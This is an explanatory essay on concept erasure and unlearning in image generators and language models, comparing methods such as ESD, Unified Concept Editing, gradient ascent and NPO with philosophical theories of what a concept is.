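# Which concept is removed when removal targets a word

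## Words, concepts and removal from a model

Concept erasure means altering a trained AI model so that it stops producing one chosen kind of content, such as a person's face or a painter's style, while the rest of its output stays the same. Many researchers call this "unlearning". The usual reason for doing it after training, given in *VisualErase* (2026), is that image generators learn from huge collections of pictures scraped from the web, which nobody can filter completely beforehand. A developer normally specifies what to remove by giving a word or a name, called the target word, but this doesn't specify how much else should be removed with it.

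Take the request "make this image generator forget horses". Whoever carries it out has to decide, or let the procedure decide, what happens to each of these:

| Test item | Relation to the word "horse" |
|---|---|
| steed | synonym, another word for the same animal |
| mare, foal | hyponyms, words for narrower kinds (the adult female, the young) |
| the animal a jockey rides | description that avoids the word |
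| a hairless horse, a three-legged horse | atypical members, odd but still horses |
| donkey | neighbour, close in looks and meaning but a different animal |
| seahorse, rocking horse | same letters, other things (a fish, a toy) |

Most people would sort most of this list quickly, removing steed and keeping donkey and seahorse. Rocking horse is harder. It is a toy, but a picture of one shows a head, a mane and four legs, so a person who wanted no horses in any picture might want it removed too. Mare and foal are both horses, but published tests disagree about whether kinds of horse should be removed.

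### From a word to a picture or a sentence

Before a text-to-image model processes a prompt, software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a rare one may be split into several. (Philosophers use "token" differently, for a single occurrence of a word.) A neural network called the text encoder then turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers the model uses to represent a word, a prompt or an image.

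The picture starts as random noise. A second network, the denoiser, removes a little of the noise at each step. Its cross-attention layers bring in the numbers from the prompt each time, so the picture gradually comes to fit the text. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, use fifty such steps in their experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an old generator that is still a standard test bed for erasure.

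The encoder mixes information between tokens, which complicates removal. *CE-SDWV* (2025) reports that tokens other than the target word's also carry information about the target, enough for the generator to draw it again. Wang and colleagues add that text encoders often treat a prompt as a bag of words, in which words for things that usually appear with the target count for nearly as much as its name. They collected these words from image captions, and their list for "horse" includes jockey, stable, saddle, racetrack and polo. Before any removal, prompts that used only these words and left out the name still produced the target in 58.7 per cent of images, averaged over five targets, though the rate varied widely between targets.

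A language model also begins with tokens and embeddings. It passes them through many layers, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Both sorts of model store what they have learned about horses in their weights, the many numbers that training adjusted. The same weights are used for other things, so neither model contains a separate file on horses that a developer could find and delete.

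### What a word picks out

A concept here is whatever lets a mind or a model sort, produce and reason about things of one kind. Philosophers disagree about what that is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main answers. Concepts may be representations in the head, something like the words of a mental language; abilities, such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them; or abstract objects, the meanings that words express.

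What counts as removing a concept depends on what a concept is. If the concept of a horse is an ability, then a generator that cannot produce a horse under any prompt has lost at least a large part of it, whatever its weights still hold. If it is an internal representation, the representation could remain intact but be blocked from affecting the output. If concepts are meanings, two names for one man may express two concepts, since a person can know both names and still learn something on hearing that George Orwell was Eric Blair. A request to forget George Orwell might then leave the concept of Eric Blair intact.

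The extension of a concept is the set of all things it applies to. The extension of the concept of a horse includes all past, present and future horses, including mares, foals and three-legged horses, but not donkeys or seahorses. Very different phrases can have the same extension, or nearly the same one. "The animal a jockey rides" has nearly the same extension as "horse", but it also includes camels, because some jockeys ride them.

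Sperber and Wilson (1998) argue in *The Mapping between the Mental and the Public Lexicon* that words and concepts are far from matching one to one. If they are right, a target word may not be enough to specify which concept to remove. "Snake" and "serpent" are two words for one concept, and "bank" is one word for several. Most people have a concept of an uncle-or-aunt but no single word for it. The most relevant example for removal is the verb "open". Someone who hears "open the washing machine" will normally lift the lid, but a plumber may understand that he should unscrew the back. No dictionary could list all such uses, so the hearer works out from the situation which concept the speaker means. Sperber and Wilson conclude that people have many times more concepts than their language has words.

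Sperber and Wilson argue against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that words and concepts correspond roughly one to one. Fodor argued that most words have no plausible definition, and that people understand "kill" as easily as "die", although killing seems to include dying. This suggests that a word stands for a single mental item rather than a bundle of simpler ones. Sperber and Wilson accept this argument but reply that a great many concepts could still have no word. Their reply looks right, though their claim that there are many times more concepts than words rests on examples and a theory of communication, and nobody has done a count. The count doesn't matter for removal, because synonyms and words with several senses exist even on Fodor's view, though they are rare, and one synonym is enough to get round a block on a word.

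Sperber and Wilson had no reason to extend their argument to removal requests, but it applies to them too, because "Forget horses" is an utterance. A human colleague who heard it would ask what it was for or make a sensible guess, while a removal procedure has only the word, and perhaps some pictures, to go on.

### Forget sets and retain sets

Unlearning in its older, stricter sense starts from data and needs no target word. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it using the training data D and a precisely specified subset F, called the forget set. The procedure should turn the trained model into one that is at least approximately indistinguishable from a model trained only on the remaining data, D \ F, called the retain set. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this task and to use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for the many projects that change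 what a model will say about a topic.

Few people who work on erasing concepts can meet that standard, because a concept such as "horse" is not a list of files. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes the Harry Potter books, which are a forget set, from Harry Potter himself, who is a concept. A model could have learned plenty about him from film reviews and fan fiction without being trained on the novels.

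When the target is a word, someone has to turn it into examples. In the looser sense that most of this research uses, the forget set is the examples the model should be trained to forget, and the retain set is the examples on which it should stay unchanged. For one of the methods they tested, Wang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion itself generate 800 images of the target and 800 of other things. If the target is "horse", a forget set made this way contains whatever the model produces for that word, probably many glossy brown animals in fields and very few hairless ones.

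Choosing the retain set raises the same difficulty as choosing the forget set. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) notes that the retain set's contents vary with the application, and a careless choice can hide damage. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) therefore splits the retain set into an adjacent part, whose examples are correlated with the forget set and so more easily harmed, and a remote part with everything else. If the target is horses, donkeys belong in the adjacent part and teapots in the remote one, so a developer who checked only teapots would miss any damage to the model's concept of donkeys.

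### Why people want removal, and where each purpose puts the line

Hardly anyone needs to remove everyday objects such as horses from a generator, but researchers use them as targets because, as Wang and colleagues explain, they have the most mature benchmarks and detectors. The requests that matter in practice concern privacy, copyright, sexual or violent images and dangerous knowledge, and they do not all require the same boundary between what is removed and what is kept.

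Removal for privacy should cover every name, nickname, likeness and identifying description of one person, without affecting a stranger with the same name. Copyright applies to works, so a publisher may object when a model recites a novel, but has no claim over the fact that the novelist wrote it. Yoon and colleagues give the example of "forget Stephen King", which could cover the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or talk about the film adaptations. A privacy lawyer would care most about the facts of his life, and a copyright lawyer about the quotations. With painters, removal targets one style and should leave others intact. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can still imitate Cézanne after Van Gogh's style has been removed.

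Some developers have excluded far more than sexual images in order to remove them. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the makers of GLIDE, an early image generator, dropped every training image that contained people, while those of Stable Diffusion 2.1 used a classifier to filter out explicit images. GLIDE's policy removes nudity, but also all portraits and crowds. Amara and colleagues make a much finer distinction. Their list says that a model should lose "nudity" but keep the statue of Venus de Milo, and lose "fight" but keep boxing. A school or a museum might classify these items differently.

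The word itself matters least when the target is dangerous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. In either case, blocking the word "bomb" would fail if users could still get the instructions by paraphrasing.

No such purpose guides the removal of "horse", so researchers have to judge for themselves what the concept includes, and their judgements differ. Wang and colleagues list pony, mare, stallion and foal, together with donkey, zebra and mule, as neighbouring concepts that the model should keep. Amara and colleagues list thoroughbred, Arabian horse and mustang as paraphrases that should be removed, and require the model to keep only mule, donkey, llama and tapir. *HII-DPO* (2026), which addresses a different problem (models that describe things absent from a picture),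 uses a synonym dictionary that lists colt, pony, mare, foal and Clydesdale under "horse".

The two tests treat mustangs differently. Wang and colleagues include them among the animals that the altered model should still draw, so a procedure that removed mustangs would score worse on their test but better on Amara and colleagues' test. Judged by extension, Amara and colleagues have the better reading of "forget horses", because a mustang is a horse. Wang and colleagues chose neighbouring concepts by their closeness inside the model, which does not distinguish a kind of horse from a near relative of horses. This choice also affects their erasure score. Their classifier gives each image one of 65 labels, including "mare" and "stallion", so a picture of a horse labelled "mare" counts as a successful removal.

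### The question and the two errors

The question is which inputs and outputs should change when removal targets a word, and which actually do. The answer has to specify both inputs and outputs, because a list of forbidden prompts would not capture what the developer wants. For example, if the prompt is "a jockey at the racetrack", the output should still include the jockey and the racetrack, and only the horse should be missing.

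S is the set of changes that should happen, and C is the set of changes that do happen. A change in S but not in C is a leak, meaning that the target's content still appears after removal. A change in C but not in S is over-removal, meaning that the model loses content it should have kept. For example, a steed that still appears in the picture is a leak, and a donkey that the generator can no longer draw is over-removal. Wang and colleagues call these errors "concept leakage" and "collateral forgetting", and Amara and colleagues call the second "over-erasure". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses "attribute leakage" for a different fault, in which a property of the erased thing appears on something else, as when a model from which couches have been erased paints the potted plant blue.

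Saha and colleagues also offer a rule for determining S. They arrange concepts in a tree and remove everything beneath the target along with it. Removing "vehicle" also removes "car" and "red car", while removing "car" also removes "red car" but not "bus". Under this rule, removing "horse" would also remove "mare" and "foal", provided that someone has already placed them under "horse" in the tree. The rule does not help with "the animal a jockey rides", because that description leads to the concept but has no branch of its own. Drawing the tree also requires a view on what makes something a horse, and theories of concepts differ on that question.

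Researchers have checked for leaks more closely than for over-removal. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for emphasizing the strength of erasure and doing little to check whether similar but distinct things survive. Changing only the part of the picture where the target appears does not fully solve the problem because, as *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, knowing where to erase does not determine what to preserve.

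It is easy to avoid either leaks or over-removal alone, since a generator that produces only grey squares never leaks and an unaltered one never over-removes. Wang and colleagues show the trade-off between the two errors with two methods applied to "horse". After ESD, which retrains the model on the target word, the generator no longer draws a horse when the prompt names one, and it still draws donkeys, but prompts about jockeys still produce horses. STEREO, which also trains the model against prompts designed to recover the target, largely stops jockey prompts from producing horses, but it ruins images of donkeys.

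## How removal procedures take a word as their target

ESD and STEREO removed different things when given the same word, "horse". What a model loses depends on what the procedure optimizes and where the word enters the calculation.

The crudest procedure is to delete every caption or document that contains a word on a list before training. With "horse" on the list, such a filter throws out a picture captioned "rocking horse" and keeps one captioned "jockey at the racetrack", because it only compares letters. A developer who later finds a gap in the list has to train the model again, which takes a great deal of computation. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Its makers filtered out explicit images rather than words, and the filter was far from complete. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues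 (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts and counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, against 796 from version 1.4. The procedures below all change a trained model or the way it reads a prompt.

### Redirecting a word in an image generator

Many procedures for image generators share one plan, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *SELECT* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026), write as a single objective. The procedure looks for a change to the model's weights that makes this sum as small as possible:

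D(edited model on the target, original model on the anchor) + λ × D(edited model on other concepts, original model on other concepts)

D measures how far apart two of the model's responses are. The procedure redirects the target word toward a replacement concept, called the anchor. If the target is "horse" and the anchor is "animal", the first term is small when the edited model responds to "horse" as the original responded to "animal". The second term, the retention term, is small when everything else has stayed the same, and λ sets its weight.

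The word enters the first term as a prompt. Someone types "horse", and the procedure changes the model's response to the embedding of that prompt. The formula does not include the concept's extension. "Steed", "mare" and "the animal a jockey rides" are absent from the first term, and they appear in the second only if somebody lists them. The effect on these prompts depends on how the change for "horse" spreads through the weights they all share. The anchor is normally a word too, and Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of anchor affects how much the edit damages related content.

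*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuning methods, which adjust the model's weights in many small training steps, from closed-form methods, which compute the new weights directly from a formula. Researchers still build on the best-known early example of each, both from 2023.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, is the fine-tuning method of Gandikota and colleagues. It needs no pictures, only the name of what should go. It exploits the fact that the generator can predict the noise in a half-finished picture x either with a prompt c or with no prompt at all. The difference between the two predictions, ε(x, c) − ε(x), is what the prompt contributes. In ordinary use, software multiplies this difference by a number greater than one so that the picture fits the prompt more closely. ESD reverses its sign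 and trains the model to predict

ε(x) − η [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets the strength. Each training step begins with the model under edit, which draws part of a picture for the prompt "horse". A frozen copy of the original then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the word and once without, and the program combines the two predictions as in the formula. Finally it adjusts the weights so that the edited model's own prediction for "horse" comes closer to the result. The published version takes 1,000 such steps.

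In the general objective, ESD's anchor is a calculated prediction rather than a word. It is what the model would predict with no prompt, pushed further away from horses. ESD has no retention term. Its notion of a concept is also unusual, since it uses only the difference that one word makes to the model's predictions. If the word "horse" tends to bring in fields and fences along with the animal, the training pushes against those as well.

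What a procedure removes depends as much on which weights are trained as on the target word. When Gandikota and colleagues trained only the cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt, Van Gogh's style disappeared from pictures whose prompt named him, and other painters' styles hardly changed. When they trained the remaining layers instead, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in other painters' styles. They recommend the first version for named artists and the second for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A request to "forget Van Gogh" therefore doesn't specify whether to remove the model's response to his name or a certain look, and a developer can do either with the same target and formula.

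They also used the second version to erase ten kinds of object by name, one at a time. On average, an image classifier recognized the target in 78.2 per cent of pictures before erasure and 12.6 per cent afterwards. Accuracy on the other nine kinds fell from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. The classifier still recognized churches in 54.2 per cent of pictures after they were erased, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but still drew the building. A larger η removes the target more thoroughly but does more damage to other concepts. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83 to 92 per cent, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7 to 34 per cent.

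Researchers call this reversal of sign negative guidance, and they have since applied it to models other than the one it was made for. *Obliviate* (2026) applies it to generators that produce a picture token by token, as a language model produces text, and finds the same trade-off between strength and image quality. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also trains toward a negatively guided prediction, but adds a constraint that limits changes in any direction other than the target's. This makes the edit more precise, but the target direction still comes from the model's response to a prompt.

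### Unified Concept Editing

A closed-form method does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices in the cross-attention layers that multiply each text embedding. One matrix produces a "key", which helps determine where in the picture the text has an effect, and another produces a "value", which carries what the text contributes there. Writing W for the old matrix and W′ for the new one, the method chooses W′ to minimize

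Σ |W′c − Wa|² + Σ |W′p − Wp|²

The first sum is over the embeddings c of the concepts to erase, each paired with its anchor a, and the second is over the embeddings p of the concepts to preserve. This is the general redirection objective with squared distance as the measure D. Because the matrix acts linearly, a formula gives the exact minimum, and the edit takes less than a minute.

The method therefore takes the word as a vector. To erase the style of the painter Kelly McKernan, it maps the embedding of her name to the output that the anchor, "art", produced before the edit. To moderate nudity, it uses the embedding of an empty prompt as the anchor. If a name has several tokens, the method aligns its last token with the last token of the anchor.

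On the same ten kinds of object, this edit cut recognition of the target from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent, and recognition of the other kinds did not fall on average, even without a list of concepts to preserve. This is much better than ESD's result, but the other nine kinds were things like golf balls and parachutes, which are far from one another in meaning. The list mattered for artists, who are closer together. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they had to preserve at least 500 others to leave the remaining styles almost untouched.

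The method is still in use. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline for newer generators because it works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections. *Empty SPACE* (2026) starts from the same objective to compute matrices with many zeros.

### How far one edit reaches

Because this kind of edit is linear, its effect on every other word follows from a short calculation. Let c be the embedding of "horse", scaled to length one, and let δ be the change that the procedure wants in the output for c. Many changes to the matrix would achieve this. The smallest of them, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is δcᵀ, the matrix that multiplies any embedding x to give

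δ (c·x)

So x receives the same change as "horse", multiplied by c·x. When x also has length one, c·x is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gandikota and colleagues' formula, applied to one target with no concepts to preserve, gives the same proportions. It also includes a term that keeps the matrix near its old value, but this weakens every change by the same factor.

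The cosines in the table were chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured in any model. The fourth column gives each embedding's share of the edit when the procedure uses only "horse". The last column gives that share when the procedure also has a retain set containing only "donkey", whose output must not change.

| Text | Cosine with "horse" | Cosine with "donkey" | Share of the edit, no retain set | Share of the edit, "donkey" retained |
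|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 1 | 0.8 | 100% | 100% |
| steed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | 72% |
| donkey | 0.8 | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| mule | 0.75 | 0.9 | 75% | 8% |
| zebra | 0.7 | 0.5 | 70% | 83% |
| the animal a jockey rides | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 17% |

Without a retain set, the synonym gets 90 per cent of the edit, the neighbour ("donkey") 80 per cent and the description ("the animal a jockey rides") only 30 per cent. Trebling the strength of the edit would bring the description up to 90 per cent, but it would also push "donkey" to 240 per cent. At every strength "donkey" moves further than the description, although a donkey is not a horse and the description nearly always refers to one. The edit affects words and phrases according to how similar their embeddings are to the target's, so it tracks meaning only as far as that similarity does.

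Retaining "donkey" changes the shape of the region. The smallest edit that still moves "horse" by δ and leaves "donkey" unchanged uses only the part of "horse" that is at right angles to "donkey". (Each share in the last column is the first cosine minus 0.8 times the second, divided by 0.36.) "Mule" barely changes because it lies close to "donkey". "Steed" and the description also overlap with "donkey", so they receive less of the edit than before and are more likely to leak. "Zebra" receives more of the edit than before. The remaining part of "horse" is smaller, so the edit along it must be larger, and "zebra" shares that part without being close enough to "donkey" to be protected. A retain set can therefore correct the boundary near the examples it contains while moving it the wrong way elsewhere.

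*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) imposes this sort of condition, requiring the change in the weights to give zero when it multiplies any preserved embedding. The method works best at the text encoder's first layer, before the encoder adds information about each token's position and mixes the tokens together. A similar rule applies to edits of an embedding itself. A formula in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) removes one concept from an image's embedding by subtracting that concept's direction in proportion to c·x, if the directions for different concepts are at right angles. Otherwise, the formula has to mix in the other directions to keep the other concepts' scores unchanged.

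The example is heavily simplified. A prompt supplies many vectors rather than one, later layers are not linear, and an 80 per cent shift in a value does not mean that 80 per cent of the donkey disappears from the picture. Fine-tuning methods such as ESD also do not follow such a simple formula. Still, Saha and colleagues found the general pattern in every erasure method they tested. The less similar a variant was to the target, the more often the edited model could still draw it, even though all these variants should have been removed under their rule.

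### Language models: from a name to a forget set

In a language model, the target word usually guides the choice of training text and does not appear in the formula. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, start from 200-token passages that the model has memorized. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the sum over the passage of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Their method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to raise the loss, which makes the passage improbable.

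To make a model forget a person this way, a developer has to turn the person's name into passages of text. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 200 famous people. The procedure receives only the name, sometimes with a short description, and the model itself writes the texts that it will then unlearn. Jin and colleagues compared these texts with Wikipedia's pages on the same people. Gradient ascent on Llama 3, an open language model, reduced its score on questions about the target from 79.6 to about 41 or 42, whichever texts were used. Its score on neighbouring knowledge fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's own texts and to 68.1 with the Wikipedia pages. The names and the algorithm were the same, so the extra damage came from the choice of text. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant material, which seems a reasonable explanation.

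Gradient ascent has a serious defect. Since log p can fall without limit, the training never finishes, and it goes on pushing at full strength against text that the model has already lost. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that the model soon collapses and produces gibberish. Their replacement minimizes

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

over the forget set, where p is the edited model's probability for an answer, p₀ is the original model's, and β is a setting. This quantity cannot fall below zero. At the start, when p equals p₀, it pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the push drops to 18 per cent of that strength once p is a tenth of p₀, and to 0.2 per cent once it is a thousandth. On TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, the method could forget half of the data, while earlier methods struggled with a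 tenth. The improvement concerns when to stop pushing, and it leaves the choice of what to push against to whoever assembles the forget set.

Refusal tuning, which Jin and colleagues call rejection tuning, trains the model to give a different answer. The model writes questions about the target, a program replaces each answer with "I do not know the answer", and the model is then trained on these pairs in the ordinary way. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classes this separately from methods that make text less probable (the paper's own proposal, Rank-One Concept Redirection, resembles the image methods in sending one concept to another). The scores that Jin and colleagues report for Llama 3 show the difference. After refusal tuning, the model's score on direct questions about the target fell from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences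 fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. Its score on direct questions about neighbouring topics also fell, from 85.3 to 45.6. The model had apparently learned to refuse a certain sort of question, including many about topics it should have kept.

There is a counterpart here to the cosine in the worked example. The gradient of the loss on some text is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that loss fastest. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, show that one small step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the loss on any other text X by approximately

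step size × (gradient on F · gradient on X)

Removing F also makes the model forget X if the gradients for F and X point the same way, and leaves X unchanged if they are at right angles. The formula doesn't include whether F and X mention the same person, so this matters only if it affects the gradients.

Kim and colleagues tested whether making a model forget some facts about a person also removes the rest. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, then used gradient ascent to make it forget only five per author. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312 for those five facts, from 0.996 to 0.624 for the other five about the same authors, and from 0.995 to 0.658 for facts about other authors. The probabilities for the unrequested facts fell about as much as those for other authors, which Kim and colleagues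 attribute to general damage to the model. In this experiment, at least, gradient ascent removed the listed facts and not everything the model knew about the person. When each request also included five facts the model had never learned, the figure for other authors fell further, to 0.412. People who request removal can easily leave out facts the model knows or include ones it doesn't, since nobody outside can see what it has memorized. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to query the model repeatedly about the named person, break its answers into simple statements, check that it gives them consistently, and build the forget set from those.

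### Finding the target in a string of text

Several procedures from 2026 are designed to locate the target in a text more precisely. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) breaks the embedding of each token in a language model's vocabulary into a sum of features, identifies the features related to the target concept, and subtracts their contribution from every token that has any. This can change tokens that are not spelled like the target word. Subtracting more than the calculated amount often removes the concept better, which suggests that the features do not capture all of it.

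Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, assign weights to tokens within the forget set. In the sentence "Stephen King was born in 1947", the date conveys the fact, while "was" and "in" belong to ordinary English, and making all of them improbable will damage the model's grammar. Each token's part of the forgetting loss is therefore multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. Earlier methods took these weights from grammatical parsers, a second model's annotations or the model's own confidence. Yüce and colleagues define a token as specific to the target if the model can lose it without getting worse on the retain set, so the retain set helps define the target. They train a small scoring function to find such tokens during unlearning, which gives a better balance of forgetting and retention on TOFU and RWKU. The weights still apply only to texts in the forget set, so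 a differently worded statement of King's age contributes nothing to the loss unless someone has included it.

Other procedures leave the weights alone and edit the prompt's embeddings each time the generator runs. They have to find the span of words in the prompt that refers to the target. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, build on a method that finds this span by embedding similarity and subtracts its contribution. With "mammal" as the target, that method misses "a poodle running in the park", even though a poodle is a mammal, because "poodle" and "mammal" are not similar enough to trigger the edit.

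Their own method first searches the prompt for the target word. If the word isn't there, the method uses WordNet, a database that arranges English words from wider categories to narrower ones, and follows up to twelve links between the word in the prompt and the target. It uses similarity only when WordNet yields no result. One safeguard ignores very broad categories such as "object", which would otherwise connect a car to an apple, and another stops "baseball bat" from counting as a mammal. On a benchmark that includes prompts like the one about the poodle, the average rate of evasion fell from 29.54 to 10.02. The improvement comes from WordNet's human-compiled record of which things are kinds of other things, which the embeddings did not supply. WordNet has no entries for most artists' styles or brand names, so the method still depends on similarity for those.

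## Concepts as definitions

Erasure procedures work from a word's embedding, from examples or, in Dai and colleagues' method, from a database of kinds. None of these inputs includes a definition of a horse. On the classical theory of concepts, such a definition matters most, because having a concept means knowing its definition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* explains that the theory requires a definition to give individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if nothing can fall under the concept without meeting it. Conditions are jointly sufficient if anything that meets all of them falls under the concept. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, because a non-square rectangle has four sides too. Adding equal sides and right angles makes the conditions jointly sufficient. Membership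 is then all or nothing, and in the theory's strictest form the definition settles every possible case. Even if every square in the world were red, "red" would not belong in the definition, because a blue square is possible.

The theory goes back at least to Plato's dialogues. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks what all pious things share and doesn't accept a list of them as an answer. He would have rejected a forget set of horse pictures for the same reason, since it only lists examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes much of the theory's appeal to its use of the same conditions to explain how people learn a concept, how they sort things under it and what it refers to. Nearly all psychologists have abandoned the theory, though some philosophers defend qualified versions. Erasure research still uses its sharp boundary between what falls under a concept and what doesn't,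 because tests usually score each image as either showing the target or not.

### The membership predicate

Writers on AI alignment often use a looser version, in which a concept is a membership predicate, a yes-or-no test for any item. The Arbital entry *Intension vs. extension* calls the test the "intensional concept" and the things that pass it the extension. For example, the extension of the test "does 2 divide x evenly?" is the even numbers. The classical theory requires conditions that a person could state, but a membership predicate can be anything that sorts items, including a neural network with millions of weights.

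In *extensions and intensions*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies the same idea to people. The test someone uses to recognize tigers is a pattern in the brain, far too large to put into words. A listener who hears only "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" might picture a giant hornet. He concludes that definitions outside mathematics usually guide a listener to a concept without fully capturing it.

If a concept is a test for what a word covers, a removal request involves two tests, the developer's and the model's, and they may disagree. In Arbital's example, a network trained to recognize cat photos will almost certainly reject some pictures that people call cat photos and accept some that people don't. Suppose that an image generator's test for "horse" accepts certain donkeys. Removing the generator's concept would also remove those donkeys, which the developer wants to keep. ESD takes its target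 from the model's response to the word, so it targets the model's version of the concept.

### Where a definition puts the boundary

The classical theory gives a boundary for removal only with the added assumption that a request to remove a concept covers everything in its extension and nothing else. In the theory, an animal is in the extension of "horse" exactly when it meets every condition in the definition. Removing "horse" should therefore remove everything that meets the conditions and leave everything else, with no cases in between.

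The conditions that define a horse describe the animal and don't mention what people call it. Removing the concept therefore removes steeds but not seahorses, despite their name. This holds even if the philosopher W. V. O. Quine was right to doubt that anyone can say clearly when two words have the same meaning, because it requires only that the animals people call steeds meet the conditions. Looking odd doesn't exempt an animal from removal unless the definition includes a condition about looks.

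If concepts are definitions, removing a concept also removes every narrower kind of it. If a mare is an adult female horse, anything that meets the conditions for being a mare also meets those for being a horse. The same is true of foals, mustangs and any future breed, which supports Saha and colleagues' rule of removing everything beneath the target in a tree of concepts. The rule does not extend to broader concepts. "Animal" has fewer conditions than "horse", so a generator should still respond to "an animal", but never with a horse.

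To apply any of this, someone has to supply a definition. The Encyclopedia of the Mind's *Classical Theory of Concepts* argues against defining a tiger as a large, meat-eating, four-legged cat with a tawny coat, dark stripes and a white belly, because a tiger with three legs and no stripes would still be a tiger. The table applies two definitions to the horse list, one by appearance, similar to the tiger definition, and one by species.

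| Test item | "A four-legged hoofed animal with a mane" | "An animal of the species *Equus caballus*" |
|---|---|---|
| steed | goes | goes |
| mare, foal | go | go |
| the animal a jockey rides | goes if it is a horse, stays if it is a camel | goes if it is a horse, stays if it is a camel |
| hairless horse | stays | goes |
| three-legged horse | stays | goes |
| donkey | goes | stays |
| seahorse | stays | stays |
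| rocking horse | stays | stays |

The definition by appearance is too narrow, because it misses two odd horses, and too broad, because it includes the donkey. The definition by species sorts the list as most people would. However, a picture doesn't show an animal's genes or ancestry, so a generated picture of a hairless horse could be identical to one of a hairless mule. *conservative concept*, an essay on how an AI system should draw a concept's boundary, gives the example of two burritos that look the same although one is poisoned, and recommends drawing the boundary around the burritos themselves rather than around images of them. A generated picture comes with no actual animal to examine, so a developer may have to choose between a definition that puts the boundary in the right place and one that somebody can check.

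The theory holds that people build most concepts out of simpler ones, as they build "vixen" from "female" and "fox". Removing "vixen" should leave both of these intact, since the model still needs them for male foxes and female badgers, which are not vixens. But a model that keeps both parts and can still combine them can rebuild the concept when a user asks for a female fox, so the removal has to block the combination, whatever prompt leads to it.

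### Games, missing definitions and vague cases

The best-known objection to the theory comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Shawver reprints the passage with commentary in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein asks readers to look at actual games and see whether they all have anything in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it is not trying to win. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but involves little skill. He finds only overlapping similarities, which he calls "family resemblances" because they are like the build, eye colour and gait that various members of a family share.

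One could define a game as anything that is a board game, a card game, a ball game, and so on through the whole list, though Wittgenstein dismisses this as playing with words. A developer could use such a list to remove games from a model, but it would not settle whether to remove a new sort of game.

Bernard Suits answered Wittgenstein with a definition of playing a game, which he shortened to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, Hurka defends the definition, which has three conditions. The player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine meets the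 first two conditions but not the third, so he is not playing a game.

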